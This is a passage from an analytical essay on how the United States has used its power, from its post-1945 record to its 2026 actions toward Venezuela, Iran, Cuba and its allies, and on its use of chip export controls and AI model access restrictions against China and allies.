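Growing strength didn't always bring more intervention. By the late 1920s the United States made over two fifths of the world's manufactured goods, yet it had agreed to limit its navy, and between 1924 and 1934 it withdrew its marines from the Dominican Republic, Nicaragua and Haiti. The occupations had become unpopular at home and in Latin America, and no foreign power forced the change. Similarly, RAND's researchers found that in later decades the United States became less likely to intervene in armed conflicts after heavy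 American combat deaths.

### What so few periods can show

Comparing the years before 1945, the Cold War and the years since gives three data points, and much else changed across those periods. American forces gained long-range aircraft and permanent bases abroad. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to more than 190, which left more governments to threaten, defend or rescue. The statistical model of Hägerdal and colleagues can allow for some of these changes, but the world moved from two great powers to one only once, so the effects of that shift are hard to separate from those of anything else that changed around 1990.

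The interventions aren't independent pieces of evidence. RAND found that the United States was substantially more likely to intervene in countries where it had intervened in the previous ten years, or near a country where it recently had. Much of the activity after 1991 grew out of a few conflicts, most clearly the one with Iraq, and a dataset that counts each new operation there makes one long conflict look like many separate decisions.

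The evidence is still good enough to reject the idea that the United States becomes more restrained as its lead grows. Its rate of intervention rose after 1991 in every count, and in 1946 it ended nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped it build the bomb. The evidence is much weaker on whether a bigger lead would bring proportionately more force, which depends on what the force could achieve. Truman turned down a war that his planners doubted they could win, and Johnson's advisers passed up a strike that might have missed its targets, so we can infer little from either decision about a president who could disarm a rival quickly and be confident of success.

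## Whether the older record still describes American conduct

Truman, Johnson and both Bushes said they valued alliances, treaties and the United Nations, even when they bypassed them. Donald Trump, president from 2017 to 2021 and again since January 2025, rarely says so. In 2026 he has captured Venezuela's president, gone to war with Iran and tried to cut off Cuba's fuel. Anyone forecasting how the United States would use a large lead in AI has to decide how much weight to give its conduct before 2017.

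### Break or habit

On one reading, Trump has broken with the order the United States built after 1945. Earlier presidents hid their coups or described their wars as the enforcement of common rules, and they seldom bullied rich democracies. Trump told *The New York Times* in January 2026 that the only thing that could stop him was "my own morality". If this reading is right, the Marshall Plan is a poor guide to future American conduct. The CIA's coups may be a poor guide too, because the people who planned them worried about getting caught.

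On the other reading, the United States in 2026 is treating countries that cannot resist it much as it always has, and the main change is that it no longer hides this. In 1954, for example, it covertly organised the coup in Guatemala.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave some support to both readings at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. He called the moment "a rupture, not a transition", but also said that countries like his had long known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest countries exempted themselves when it suited them.

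American treatment of Venezuela, Iran and Cuba cannot settle the dispute alone, since Washington would be expected to coerce countries like them under either reading. Its treatment of Denmark, Canada and Japan is a better test, because the older record suggests that the United States treats rich allies well.

### Venezuela

From September 2025 the American military attacked boats that it accused of carrying drugs, killing at least 115 people in 35 strikes. On 3 January 2026 American special forces seized Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas and flew them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. According to Just Security's *International Law and the U.S. Military and Law Enforcement Operations in Venezuela*, the operation took less than 30 minutes, and Venezuelan officials said it killed at least 80 people. Trump announced that the United States would "run" the country until there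 could be a proper transition.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the operation as an arrest, and said the air strikes had protected the people making it. The government had already told the Security Council that drug cartels' actions amounted to an armed attack on the United States. Trump's explanation was broader. Fortune (2026) reports that when a reporter asked how running a South American country put America first, he said he wanted good neighbours, stability and energy. He has also argued that Venezuela stole American oil when Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, nationalised foreign companies' assets.

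Just Security's lawyers reject all of this. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, and Washington did not have that authority. Drug trafficking has never counted as an armed attack. No state may make arrests on another's territory without that state's consent, and a sitting head of state is immune from arrest abroad even if other governments refuse to recognise him. The lawyers agree with the administration that Maduro's last election was neither free nor fair and that Chávez seized some oil assets unlawfully in 2007, but they do not think either fact permits an invasion.

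The American government has been unusually frank about its control of Venezuela. Ara's *Trump says he is leading the charge in Venezuela* describes an NBC interview in which Trump listed the officials overseeing the country and, when asked who was at the top, answered "Me." *White House Says It Will 'Dictate' the Decisions of the Venezuelan Government*, an article on an anti-war news site, reports that his press secretary said Washington would dictate the interim authorities' decisions. But Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's vice president and then acting president, insisted that no foreign agent was running Venezuela.

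Most of Washington's leverage over Venezuela comes from oil. Axios' *Trump says U.S. stretch in Venezuela could last 18 months* (2026) reports that in January Rubio proposed an "oil quarantine" to make the new leaders comply. Under a deal whose terms neither government has published, American officials work with trading companies to sell Venezuelan oil, put the proceeds in accounts they control, and release money to Caracas for purposes the two governments have agreed on. The White House's executive order *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue* (2026) shields those accounts from Venezuela's creditors.

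A State Department official said in April that $3 billion had passed through the accounts, and Trump reportedly said in July that the United States had collected more than $13 billion from the oil. Both figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela's Post-Maduro Political Transition and U.S. Policy* (2026). The official also promised quarterly audits by the accounting firm KPMG, but by July another official described KPMG's work only as "monitoring".

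In late August, Trump announced an agreement to take control of 65 billion barrels of Venezuelan oil, more than a fifth of the country's reserves as reported in Madhani's *Trump says U.S. has entered deal with Venezuela* (2026). The Pentagon is taking 35 percent of a private company that will work 17 large fields, and the United States can buy a fifth of the oil at cost. In Axios' *U.S. officials defend deal with controversial Venezuelan oil baron* (2026), an American official argued that the alternative was Russian and Chinese control, and said of the company's much-investigated owner that "we make choices like this all over the world". Jason Bordoff, an energy scholar at Columbia University, compared the arrangement to Britain's control of Persian oil a century ago, which Mosaddegh ended in 1951.

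Washington did not put the opposition in power, although the State Department had called Edmundo González the rightful winner of the 2024 election and opposition leader María Corina Machado had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Irish Times' *Two meetings, one clear choice* (2026) reports that a CIA analysis before the raid cast doubt on whether her side could control the country. The White House preferred Rodríguez, and Rubio set out a plan for stability first, then economic recovery and reconciliation, then a democratic transition.

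The acting government has since passed an amnesty law, released some political prisoners and loosened its ties with Cuba and Iran. Washington also sent about 2,000 military personnel and committed more than 386 million dollars in aid and other support after two earthquakes killed over 6,100 Venezuelans in June. But according to the Congressional Research Service, Rodríguez and her brother, who heads the legislature, have used American backing to consolidate power. The interior minister kept his job although American prosecutors have indicted him. Chatham House (2026) warned in April that postponing elections for too long could entrench what is left of the repressive state.

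Nobody has set a date for Venezuela's election. In July Trump said that Venezuelans were "not ready yet" (PBS, *Trump says Venezuela is 'not ready yet' for elections*, 2026). Machado came home on 25 October, and the next day the Trump administration presented a road map. It starts with judicial and electoral reform, after which Rodríguez would declare the presidency vacant and an election would follow (La Prensa, *La ruta de Estados Unidos para Venezuela*, 2026). RTVE's *EE.UU. busca que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) puts the vacancy in 2027. Rodríguez's movement would rather wait until 2028, when Washington may have less power to press it, according to GZERO Media's *Is Venezuela's transition beginning under Washington's script*.

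On 9 November Trump said that the United States was totally in charge of Venezuela and that elections would happen at some point (Mendoza, *Trump Says US Is in Charge of Venezuela*, 2026). By 7 December Delcy Rodríguez and Corina Machado were both campaigning for president, although there was still no electoral calendar and the United States had not approved one (Cooperativa, *La desatada campaña presidencial de Delcy Rodríguez y Corina Machado*, 2026).

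The closest precedent is Panama in 1989, when the United States also invaded to seize a ruler it had indicted for drug crimes. There it claimed the approval of the man who had won the last election and installed him, but in Venezuela it kept the ruler's deputy in power and took charge of the oil. The shielded accounts also have a precedent, since President George W. Bush signed a similar order in 2003 to protect Iraq's oil revenue, although the Security Council had endorsed the fund that held the revenue and created an international board to monitor it.

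In Venezuela, Washington removed the leader and kept his system, the method that Downes and Monten found least likely to produce a democracy. The road map may still lead to a fair election, which would make Venezuela one of the exceptions. Washington would face a harder test if the elected government then wanted to cancel the oil deal.

### Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to give up 98 percent of its enriched uranium and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. Trump left the agreement in 2018, saying it ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and reimposed sanctions that cut Iranian oil exports by more than half. Iran then began to break the nuclear limits. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran*, the UN's nuclear agency judged that the American strikes on three nuclear sites in June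 2025 set the programme back by only months.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while the American and Iranian governments were still negotiating and after Iran had refused to stop all enrichment. Trump said his goals were to destroy Iran's missile capabilities and navy, end its support for armed groups abroad and prevent it from ever getting a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to take over their government. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989.

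The regime survived, and a council of clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases in five countries, hit the Gulf states' airports and oil plants, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. The United States replied with a naval blockade. A human rights group has documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and an American strike on a primary school killed at least 175 people. Thirteen American service members have died.

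Several agreements have paused the fighting without ending it.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Two-week ceasefire, with occasional strikes afterwards |
| 14 June | Interim deal through Pakistan: sixty days without fighting and a reopened strait |
| Late June | New exchange of strikes, then an agreement to stop |
| July | Trump says the ceasefire is over, while talks continue |
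| August | Another truce, with the dispute over the strait unresolved |
| 7 December | Talks stalled, the blockade in force and strikes continuing |

Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) observed in August that neither of two major diplomatic efforts had produced a lasting agreement. Little had changed by December. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reports that an American fighter jet went down over the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, apparently because another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that "there is no trust", because whenever Iran negotiated with the Americans, they either started a war or broke their agreements. Araghchi is not impartial, and Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme for years, but the United States did leave the 2015 agreement and did attack during the talks. A later American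 promise to Iran will therefore be hard to believe, whoever makes it.

The moral case for the war is stronger than for most in this history. The regime armed Hamas and Hezbollah, and estimates suggest it killed more than 6,000 of its own people during protests that began in December 2025. The legal case is weaker. The Security Council had not authorized the war, so its legality depended on an actual or imminent armed attack by Iran. Iranian-backed militias had attacked American and allied forces more than 170 times after October 2023, but most of those attacks were about two years old, and the possibility that Iran might later build a bomb does not count as an attack.

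The nearest precedent is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which was also a preventive war over a weapons programme, fought without the UN's authority. This time, however, the president did not seek a Security Council resolution or a vote in Congress beforehand, sent no army to occupy the country, and killed its leader in the opening strikes.

By late June, the Gulf states that host American bases had lost faith in the American security guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). They had accepted the bases for decades as protection against Iran, but in 2026 the bases made them targets in a war they did not start.

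### Cuba

Venezuela had sent Cuba subsidised oil since Chávez's time. On 11 January 2026, eight days after the raid on Caracas, Trump said these shipments would stop and told Cuba to make a deal before it was too late. At the end of the month he declared a national emergency and threatened tariffs on any country that supplied Cuba with oil. Mexico, Cuba's other main supplier, suspended its deliveries. The Cuban government rationed fuel, and the already common blackouts grew longer.

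In his order Trump accused Cuba of helping Russia, China, Iran and armed groups hostile to the United States, and he offered to change course if Havana aligned itself with American policy. Rubio told senators in January that the administration would love to see the regime change, but that this did not mean the United States would bring the change about. American law already makes lifting most of the embargo conditional on a transition to democracy. In February the Treasury allowed companies to resell Venezuelan oil to Cuba's private businesses, which suggests that officials wanted to put pressure on the state more than on its citizens. It is hard to do one without the other, because the state runs the power stations and hospitals.

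Other governments have objected to the wider embargo on Cuba for decades. In October 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 165 to 7 to call for its end, and many countries regard American penalties on third parties that trade with Cuba as unlawful.

Of the three cases, Cuba fits the old pattern best. The current policy closely resembles that of 1960, when a State Department official proposed in a secret memorandum to bring about "hunger, desperation and overthrow of government" and Washington pressed oil companies not to refine Soviet crude for Cuba. But officials now state much of the aim in public, and the Soviet Union no longer exists to supply the island.

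### Tariffs, Greenland and the allies

During his first term, Trump treated allies roughly but within limits. He put tariffs on their steel in 2018, citing national security, and complained about NATO's costs. Yet NATO took in Montenegro and North Macedonia, and American troops stayed in Europe.

His second term has been much harder on them. In April 2025 he announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all imports, with higher rates for dozens of countries, including Japan and the members of the European Union. He argued that foreign trade barriers had hollowed out American industry. Most allies bargained rather than retaliated. The EU accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports, and Japan promised 550 billion dollars of investment in the United States. Trump set Brazil's rate at 50 percent, partly because he objected to the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, but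 a Brazilian court still convicted Bolsonaro.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the emergency law Trump had used does not authorise tariffs. This also removed the legal basis for the tariffs he had threatened over Cuba. The same day, he announced a new, temporary tariff under another law. Nixon's 1971 surcharge is the obvious precedent, but he lifted it after four months, once the allies had agreed to new exchange rates, and did not use it to influence a criminal trial.

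Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, is the clearest departure from the way earlier presidents treated allies. He proposed buying it in 2019. In his second term he said he needed it for defence against Russia and China, and for a year he declined to rule out force. In January 2026 he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs that would last until they agreed to a sale. Truman's government also tried to buy Greenland, offering 100 million dollars in gold in 1946, but it accepted Denmark's refusal and settled for bases under a 1951 treaty that is still in force.

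Trump gave up the threat within a week. European governments had refused to sell and begun to prepare retaliation, and American share prices had fallen sharply. He told the Davos meeting that he would not use force, and dropped the tariffs after talks with NATO's secretary general. Like France in 1950, the Europeans had something to withhold and were willing to refuse. Venezuela had no such leverage. The outcome is some comfort to rich countries, although no NATO member had ever had to ask whether the alliance's leader might take its territory.

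The National Security Strategy of December 2025 says that the days of the United States "propping up the entire world order like Atlas" are over. It blames earlier officials for seeking permanent domination of the world and professes a preference for not intervening abroad. But it also announces a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, under which outside powers may not own or control vital assets in the Americas. American forces captured Maduro a month later. The strategy also warns that Europe faces "civilizational erasure" and openly proposes to encourage resistance inside European countries to the direction their governments are taking, whereas American officials kept their decades of interference in Italian elections secret.

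### Leaving and rejoining

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, which he described as wasteful or contrary to American interests. One was the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Earlier presidents had also left international bodies and agreements, but none had left so many at once. Reagan left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in 1984, and George W. Bush abandoned the Kyoto Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

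The larger agreements show how much Biden was able to restore between Trump's two terms.

| Body or agreement | First Trump term | Biden | Second Trump term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | Left in 2020 | Rejoined in 2021 | Left again in January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | Gave notice in 2020 | Cancelled the notice in 2021 | Left in January 2026 |
| UNESCO | Left in 2018 | Rejoined in 2023 | Gave notice to leave in December 2026 |
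| Iran nuclear agreement | Left in 2018 | Negotiated but did not return | Attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026 |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership (trade) | Left in 2017 | Did not return | Still outside |

### Whether the old course could return

Many Democrats expect the older policy to return. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, told Europeans at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 that Trump was temporary and would be gone in three years. Biden's presidency shows what a return can achieve. Besides rejoining the bodies in the table, he led the Western effort to arm Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022, and NATO admitted Finland and Sweden. Congress has also protected parts of the older policy. In 2023 it barred any president from leaving NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or a new law, and in 2025 it restricted cuts to American forces in Europe. On Venezuela, the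 Congressional Research Service describes a bipartisan Senate resolution supporting free elections and a House bill that would make the administration account for the oil money.

Biden only partly restored the older approach. He kept Trump's tariffs on China and stayed out of the Pacific trade agreement, and when he left Afghanistan in 2021, several allies complained that he had hardly consulted them. Within a year of returning to office, Trump undid most of what Biden had restored. Governments that relied on American commitments in 2021 have seen how briefly those commitments lasted, and are likely to discount the next president's promises even if that president means them.

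Stephen Wertheim, a historian at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks American foreign policy is unstable for reasons that go beyond one president. *The End of Primacy Without Pain* (Wertheim, 2026) describes a bargain from the 1990s in which Americans would pay "minimal costs to dominate a fundamentally unthreatening world". Experts in both parties now see grave threats from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In 2024 a commission created by Congress proposed raising defence spending from about 3 percent of national output to Cold War levels, which ranged from 5 to 17 percent, and admitted that this would mean higher taxes and cuts to pensions and health care. But voters have kept choosing candidates who promise less war. Wertheim blames this gap and partisanship for the wild swings between administrations, and he expects the instability to last until the country reduces its commitments or accepts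 higher costs.

The war with Iran fits this account only partly. Trump had told voters he would deter enemies cheaply, then started a war that was still going on nine months later. By August he was under pressure over petrol prices, and the government had drawn the emergency oil reserve down by more than 100 million barrels since the start of the year. Public reluctance did not prevent the war, though it may help explain why he sent no army. If Wertheim is right, the United States is unlikely to attempt another occupation like Iraq's, but quick and cheap coercion remains attractive, especially if, as in Venezuela, the target's own oil can help pay for it.

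Gideon Rose, of the Council on Foreign Relations, has a higher opinion of the old order but doubts nearly as much that it will return. In *After Hegemony*, he credits it with unprecedented peace among great powers and with prosperity well beyond the United States and its allies. He traces the loss of public support to Afghanistan, Iraq and the 2008 financial crisis, all before Trump. He does not think repeating the old case for leadership will win the public back. But he points out that giving up leadership does not remove the problems it was supposed to manage, so a later president will have to decide which parts of the order to keep.

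Wertheim and Rose both suggest that the change is not Trump's doing alone. If they are right, forecasters should not treat his years in office as a temporary departure from earlier American conduct, although neither account implies that a president would have to threaten Denmark.

### Which record to use

One way to choose among parts of the older record is to ask which would have best predicted 2026. Someone who in 2016 had studied only the Marshall Plan and NATO would have expected none of the main events of 2026. Someone who had studied O'Rourke's covert operations, or the wars that Robert Wright counts, would have found Venezuela, Iran and Cuba unsurprising but would not have expected Greenland. The theory that unrivalled power corrupts is weaker than it might seem, because the United States treated its allies worse in 2026 than in 1999, even though China had become much stronger and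 the United States was less free of rivals.

Ikenberry's theory also fits recent American conduct poorly. According to the theory, China's rise should have made American officials value the rules more, but they loosened their commitments. They may think the rules now help China more than the United States, or they may care less about the distant future than the theory assumes. Waltz's view that a dominant country's policy follows the impulses of whoever is in office fits the last ten years better.

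For weak countries that oppose Washington, the whole of the older record is still useful for forecasting. Eighty years of evidence point the same way, and 2026 adds three more cases. The difference is that Washington now acts openly. Congress, the courts and foreign governments can see an open operation and object to it, which they could not do while the CIA was buying crowds in Tehran. But acting openly also lets a president send the air force and keep the oil revenue for years, while an operation he had to deny could use only a few hundred exiles.

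The older record has become a less reliable guide to how the United States would treat rich allies, so the range of plausible outcomes is wider. It runs from something like the alliance under Biden to a United States that charges for protection, makes territorial demands, and gives way only when an ally can hurt it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his conduct is the best evidence for an AI lead that arrives before then. A lead that arrives in the 2030s would pass to presidents nobody can name yet, and the swings in policy since 2017 would be better evidence than either Trump's or Biden's policy.

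Several developments after 2028 would show that the change is lasting:

- A Democratic president, or a Republican critical of Trump, keeps the American stake in Venezuelan oil and goes on controlling the revenue.
- Washington punishes an elected Venezuelan government for trying to renegotiate.
- Congress writes broad tariffs on allies into law, so that they no longer depend on one president's reading of an old statute.
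- Neither party is willing to put a new alliance or arms control treaty before the Senate.
- European and Asian allies build defences that assume American absence. Britain and France took a first step in July 2025, when they agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely.

The opposite developments would support those who expect the United States to return to its old course. A single friendly administration would not be enough evidence, since Biden's was friendly and did not settle the question. Two presidents in a row, from different parties, would have to keep the same commitments.

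## How the United States uses its lead in AI and chips today

The United States leads in AI by enough to withhold things that other countries want, though its advantage is not decisive. In May 2025 it had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both used that lead against China and made rules that also bound allies.

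### How a chokepoint works

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman wrote about "weaponized interdependence", in which a state coerces other countries through the networks that connect their economies. Payments, data and supply chains tend to run through a few hubs, because new users gain most by connecting where others already have. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

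*Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) gives the usual example of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages among more than 11,000 financial institutions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT's American data centre. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks on the EU's orders, while Congress was preparing penalties against SWIFT itself. The banks returned in 2016 under the nuclear agreement. When Trump left the agreement in 2018, the EU wanted to preserve it, but SWIFT cut off Iranian banks again because the banks that own it could not risk losing access to dollars. Britain, France and Germany set up a separate channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

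The supply of advanced AI chips similarly depends on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the most precise machines in TSMC's factories come from a single Dutch company, ASML. American firms supply much of the design software and other equipment. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has claimed authority over some chips made entirely abroad, on the ground that American technology helped to make them. But the United States has less control over chips than over the dollar, because Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan each control part of the supply chain.

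### Chip controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring a licence, which it expected to refuse, for selling the most advanced AI chips to China. It also restricted sales of the machines needed to make such chips and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. The administration said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation and its surveillance of its own people. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had set a broader goal of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

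The United States restricted exports to China before its allies had agreed to do the same, and American equipment makers worried that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their Chinese customers. The Dutch trade minister said that her country would not simply copy the American rules. After months of pressure, both governments agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own exports. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's machines in September. When the United States claimed authority over more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, but it did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan.

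The United States needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so it bargained with both countries, much as it had with France over German rearmament. This time it got most of what it wanted, and the allies gave up sales to support a policy they had not designed.

Nvidia designed slower chips for China that stayed just under US export limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits to cover those chips. It also began requiring licences for exports to more than forty other countries, because chips sold there might end up in China.

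Anthropic, which supports the controls, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons, and in October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export. Within weeks, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which Beijing suspended the new controls for a year and Washington suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

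### Sorting the world into tiers

A week before leaving office in January 2025, Biden's officials issued a rule on the spread of AI that divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Who was in it | Advanced AI chips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Close partners | 18 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost no limit |
| Most of the world | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Portugal, Singapore and Switzerland | Roughly 50,000 per country through 2027, more for approved companies or by agreement with Washington |
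| Countries under arms embargo | About two dozen, including China, Russia and Iran | None |

American cloud companies with blanket approval had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one country in the middle group. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

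The tiers put ten EU members among the close partners and seventeen under the cap. Portugal was a founding member of NATO, and Poland spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does, yet both were grouped with countries that had no alliance. The European Commission protested that selling chips to the EU was an opportunity for the United States rather than a risk. Biden's government issued the rule while on good terms with Europe, so coercion of allies should not be treated as Trump's invention.

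Trump's Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. It said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The administration replaced it with country-by-country bargaining. That was better for governments with money or a good relationship with Trump, but the rule had at least set out every country's limit and how to raise it.

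### Selling the American system

In July 2025 the administration published an AI Action Plan that treated the spread of American AI as a strategic aim. The administration argued that countries would turn to America's rivals if the United States did not meet foreign demand. An executive order the same day directed the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of companies would offer chips, data systems, models, security and applications as one package, with help from government lenders.

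The plan called for allies to adopt American export controls and not to sell China goods that American companies were barred from selling there. If they sold them anyway, it recommended using tariffs and American authority over foreign-made goods to make them comply. Marshall aid also came with conditions, but American companies could not later switch off the machinery it paid for.

The best-known chip deals were with Gulf monarchies. Trump announced a vast data centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centres too. In November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top chips, or the equivalent, for each of two companies, the Emirati G42 and the Saudi Humain, if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had removed Huawei equipment under American pressure before Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in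 it in 2024. Neither country is a democracy, but both had capital, energy and a willingness to side with Washington, the kind of strategic value that had helped Franco's Spain.

In April 2025 the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the export controls, and in July it let them resume. Phenomenal World (2025) credits the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued it was better for China to depend on American-designed chips than to go without. Former officials from Trump's first term called the reversal a strategic misstep. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from such chip sales to China.

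That December Trump allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200, to China in return for 25 percent of the price. Rules issued the next month required the chips to be tested in the United States before shipment and limited China's purchases to half the number sold to American customers. A quarter of the price would be poor compensation for a grave military danger, so the deals suggest that officials also saw exemptions from the controls as something to sell.

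### The models withdrawn in June 2026

The tier rule never took effect, so the first real use of export controls on models came in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of organisations Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with stronger safeguards.

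On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it saw had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Like the McMahon Act of 1946, the order made no exception for allies.

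The practical harm abroad was small. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) points out that a comparable OpenAI model was still available and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public services. Some organisations kept Mythos Preview throughout, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Techzine. But the EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, and it lost that access within days. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The European Commission's spokesman told Euronews (2026) that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners.

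On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies. It lifted the restrictions four days later, after a review of the security concerns described in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 was back in use worldwide on 1 July.

Foreigners may not have been the real target of the order. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since early in the year over the company's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order was another move against the company in that dispute. Shamir thinks officials may have wanted to stop the release for Americans too, and used export controls because they already had that power. The Center for American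 Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is very critical of the administration but accepts that the concern about Mythos may have been legitimate.

Whatever the motive, hundreds of millions of people lost a product because of a dispute in Washington that most of them had no part in. Waltz expected this of a country whose policy follows domestic impulse, and a foreign government would find it harder to plan for than hostility.

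The order also weakens the argument that American foreign policy is a poor guide to private AI companies. Anthropic disagreed with the government but complied the same day. On 5 June a national security directive had required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, despite the legal battle. Segal writes that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, in its operations in Iran.

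### Who outside the United States gets the strongest models

Foreigners' access has depended on both company decisions and government permission. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. In May, after meeting the American treasury secretary in Tokyo, Japan's finance minister said her country would get Mythos within two weeks. PixelMind's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access* reports that three of Japan's largest banks were expected to be among the first users. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the Commission, by contrast, was told it would need American permission. By July Anthropic was working with the government to extend Mythos to more international partners.

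At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described as American companies. The wider launch had to wait for official approval in July. The administration finished a framework for such releases in August but did not publish it.

At its June summit the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which would probably suit Japan and Britain. Most countries are not in the G7 and cannot send a finance minister to bargain for their banks, although their hospitals and power grids run on much of the same software. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from criminals is reasonable, but a rule based on nationality also keeps it from the people defending those systems.

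### Plans to depend on America less

The June order gave new force to existing European plans. The Commission had announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a proposed law to expand European cloud and AI infrastructure. In November its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders that Europe planned seven large AI computing centres for about 30 billion euros. By Shamir's figures, Meta alone expected to spend 125 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026. European companies have also fallen behind in models and lack power stations and large data centres, according to The Decoder.

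Others are looking for smaller forms of independence. British defence companies, including BAE Systems, announced a "fully sovereign" model. France's domestic intelligence agency is replacing software from the American company Palantir with a French product, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists regional models in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Some of these efforts rely on Chinese models. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download Qwen's weights and run them locally, so neither Washington nor Beijing can easily withdraw a copy already in use.

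Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, according to his office, and wants to pursue it when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. It would cover human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The aims are worthwhile, but nothing in the outline would prevent another sudden withdrawal.

Shamir recommends that Europe host more of the data centres that American companies need, so that a cut-off would hurt those companies too. A reader replied that the June order had applied even to foreigners inside American laboratories, so the power to cut off access depended on where a company was legally based, not where its machines were. The reply is right about the law, but a cut-off would still be politically harder if American companies had more to lose. ASML may already give Europe its strongest leverage, provided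 that the Dutch were willing to use it against an ally.

### Whether dependence amounts to empire

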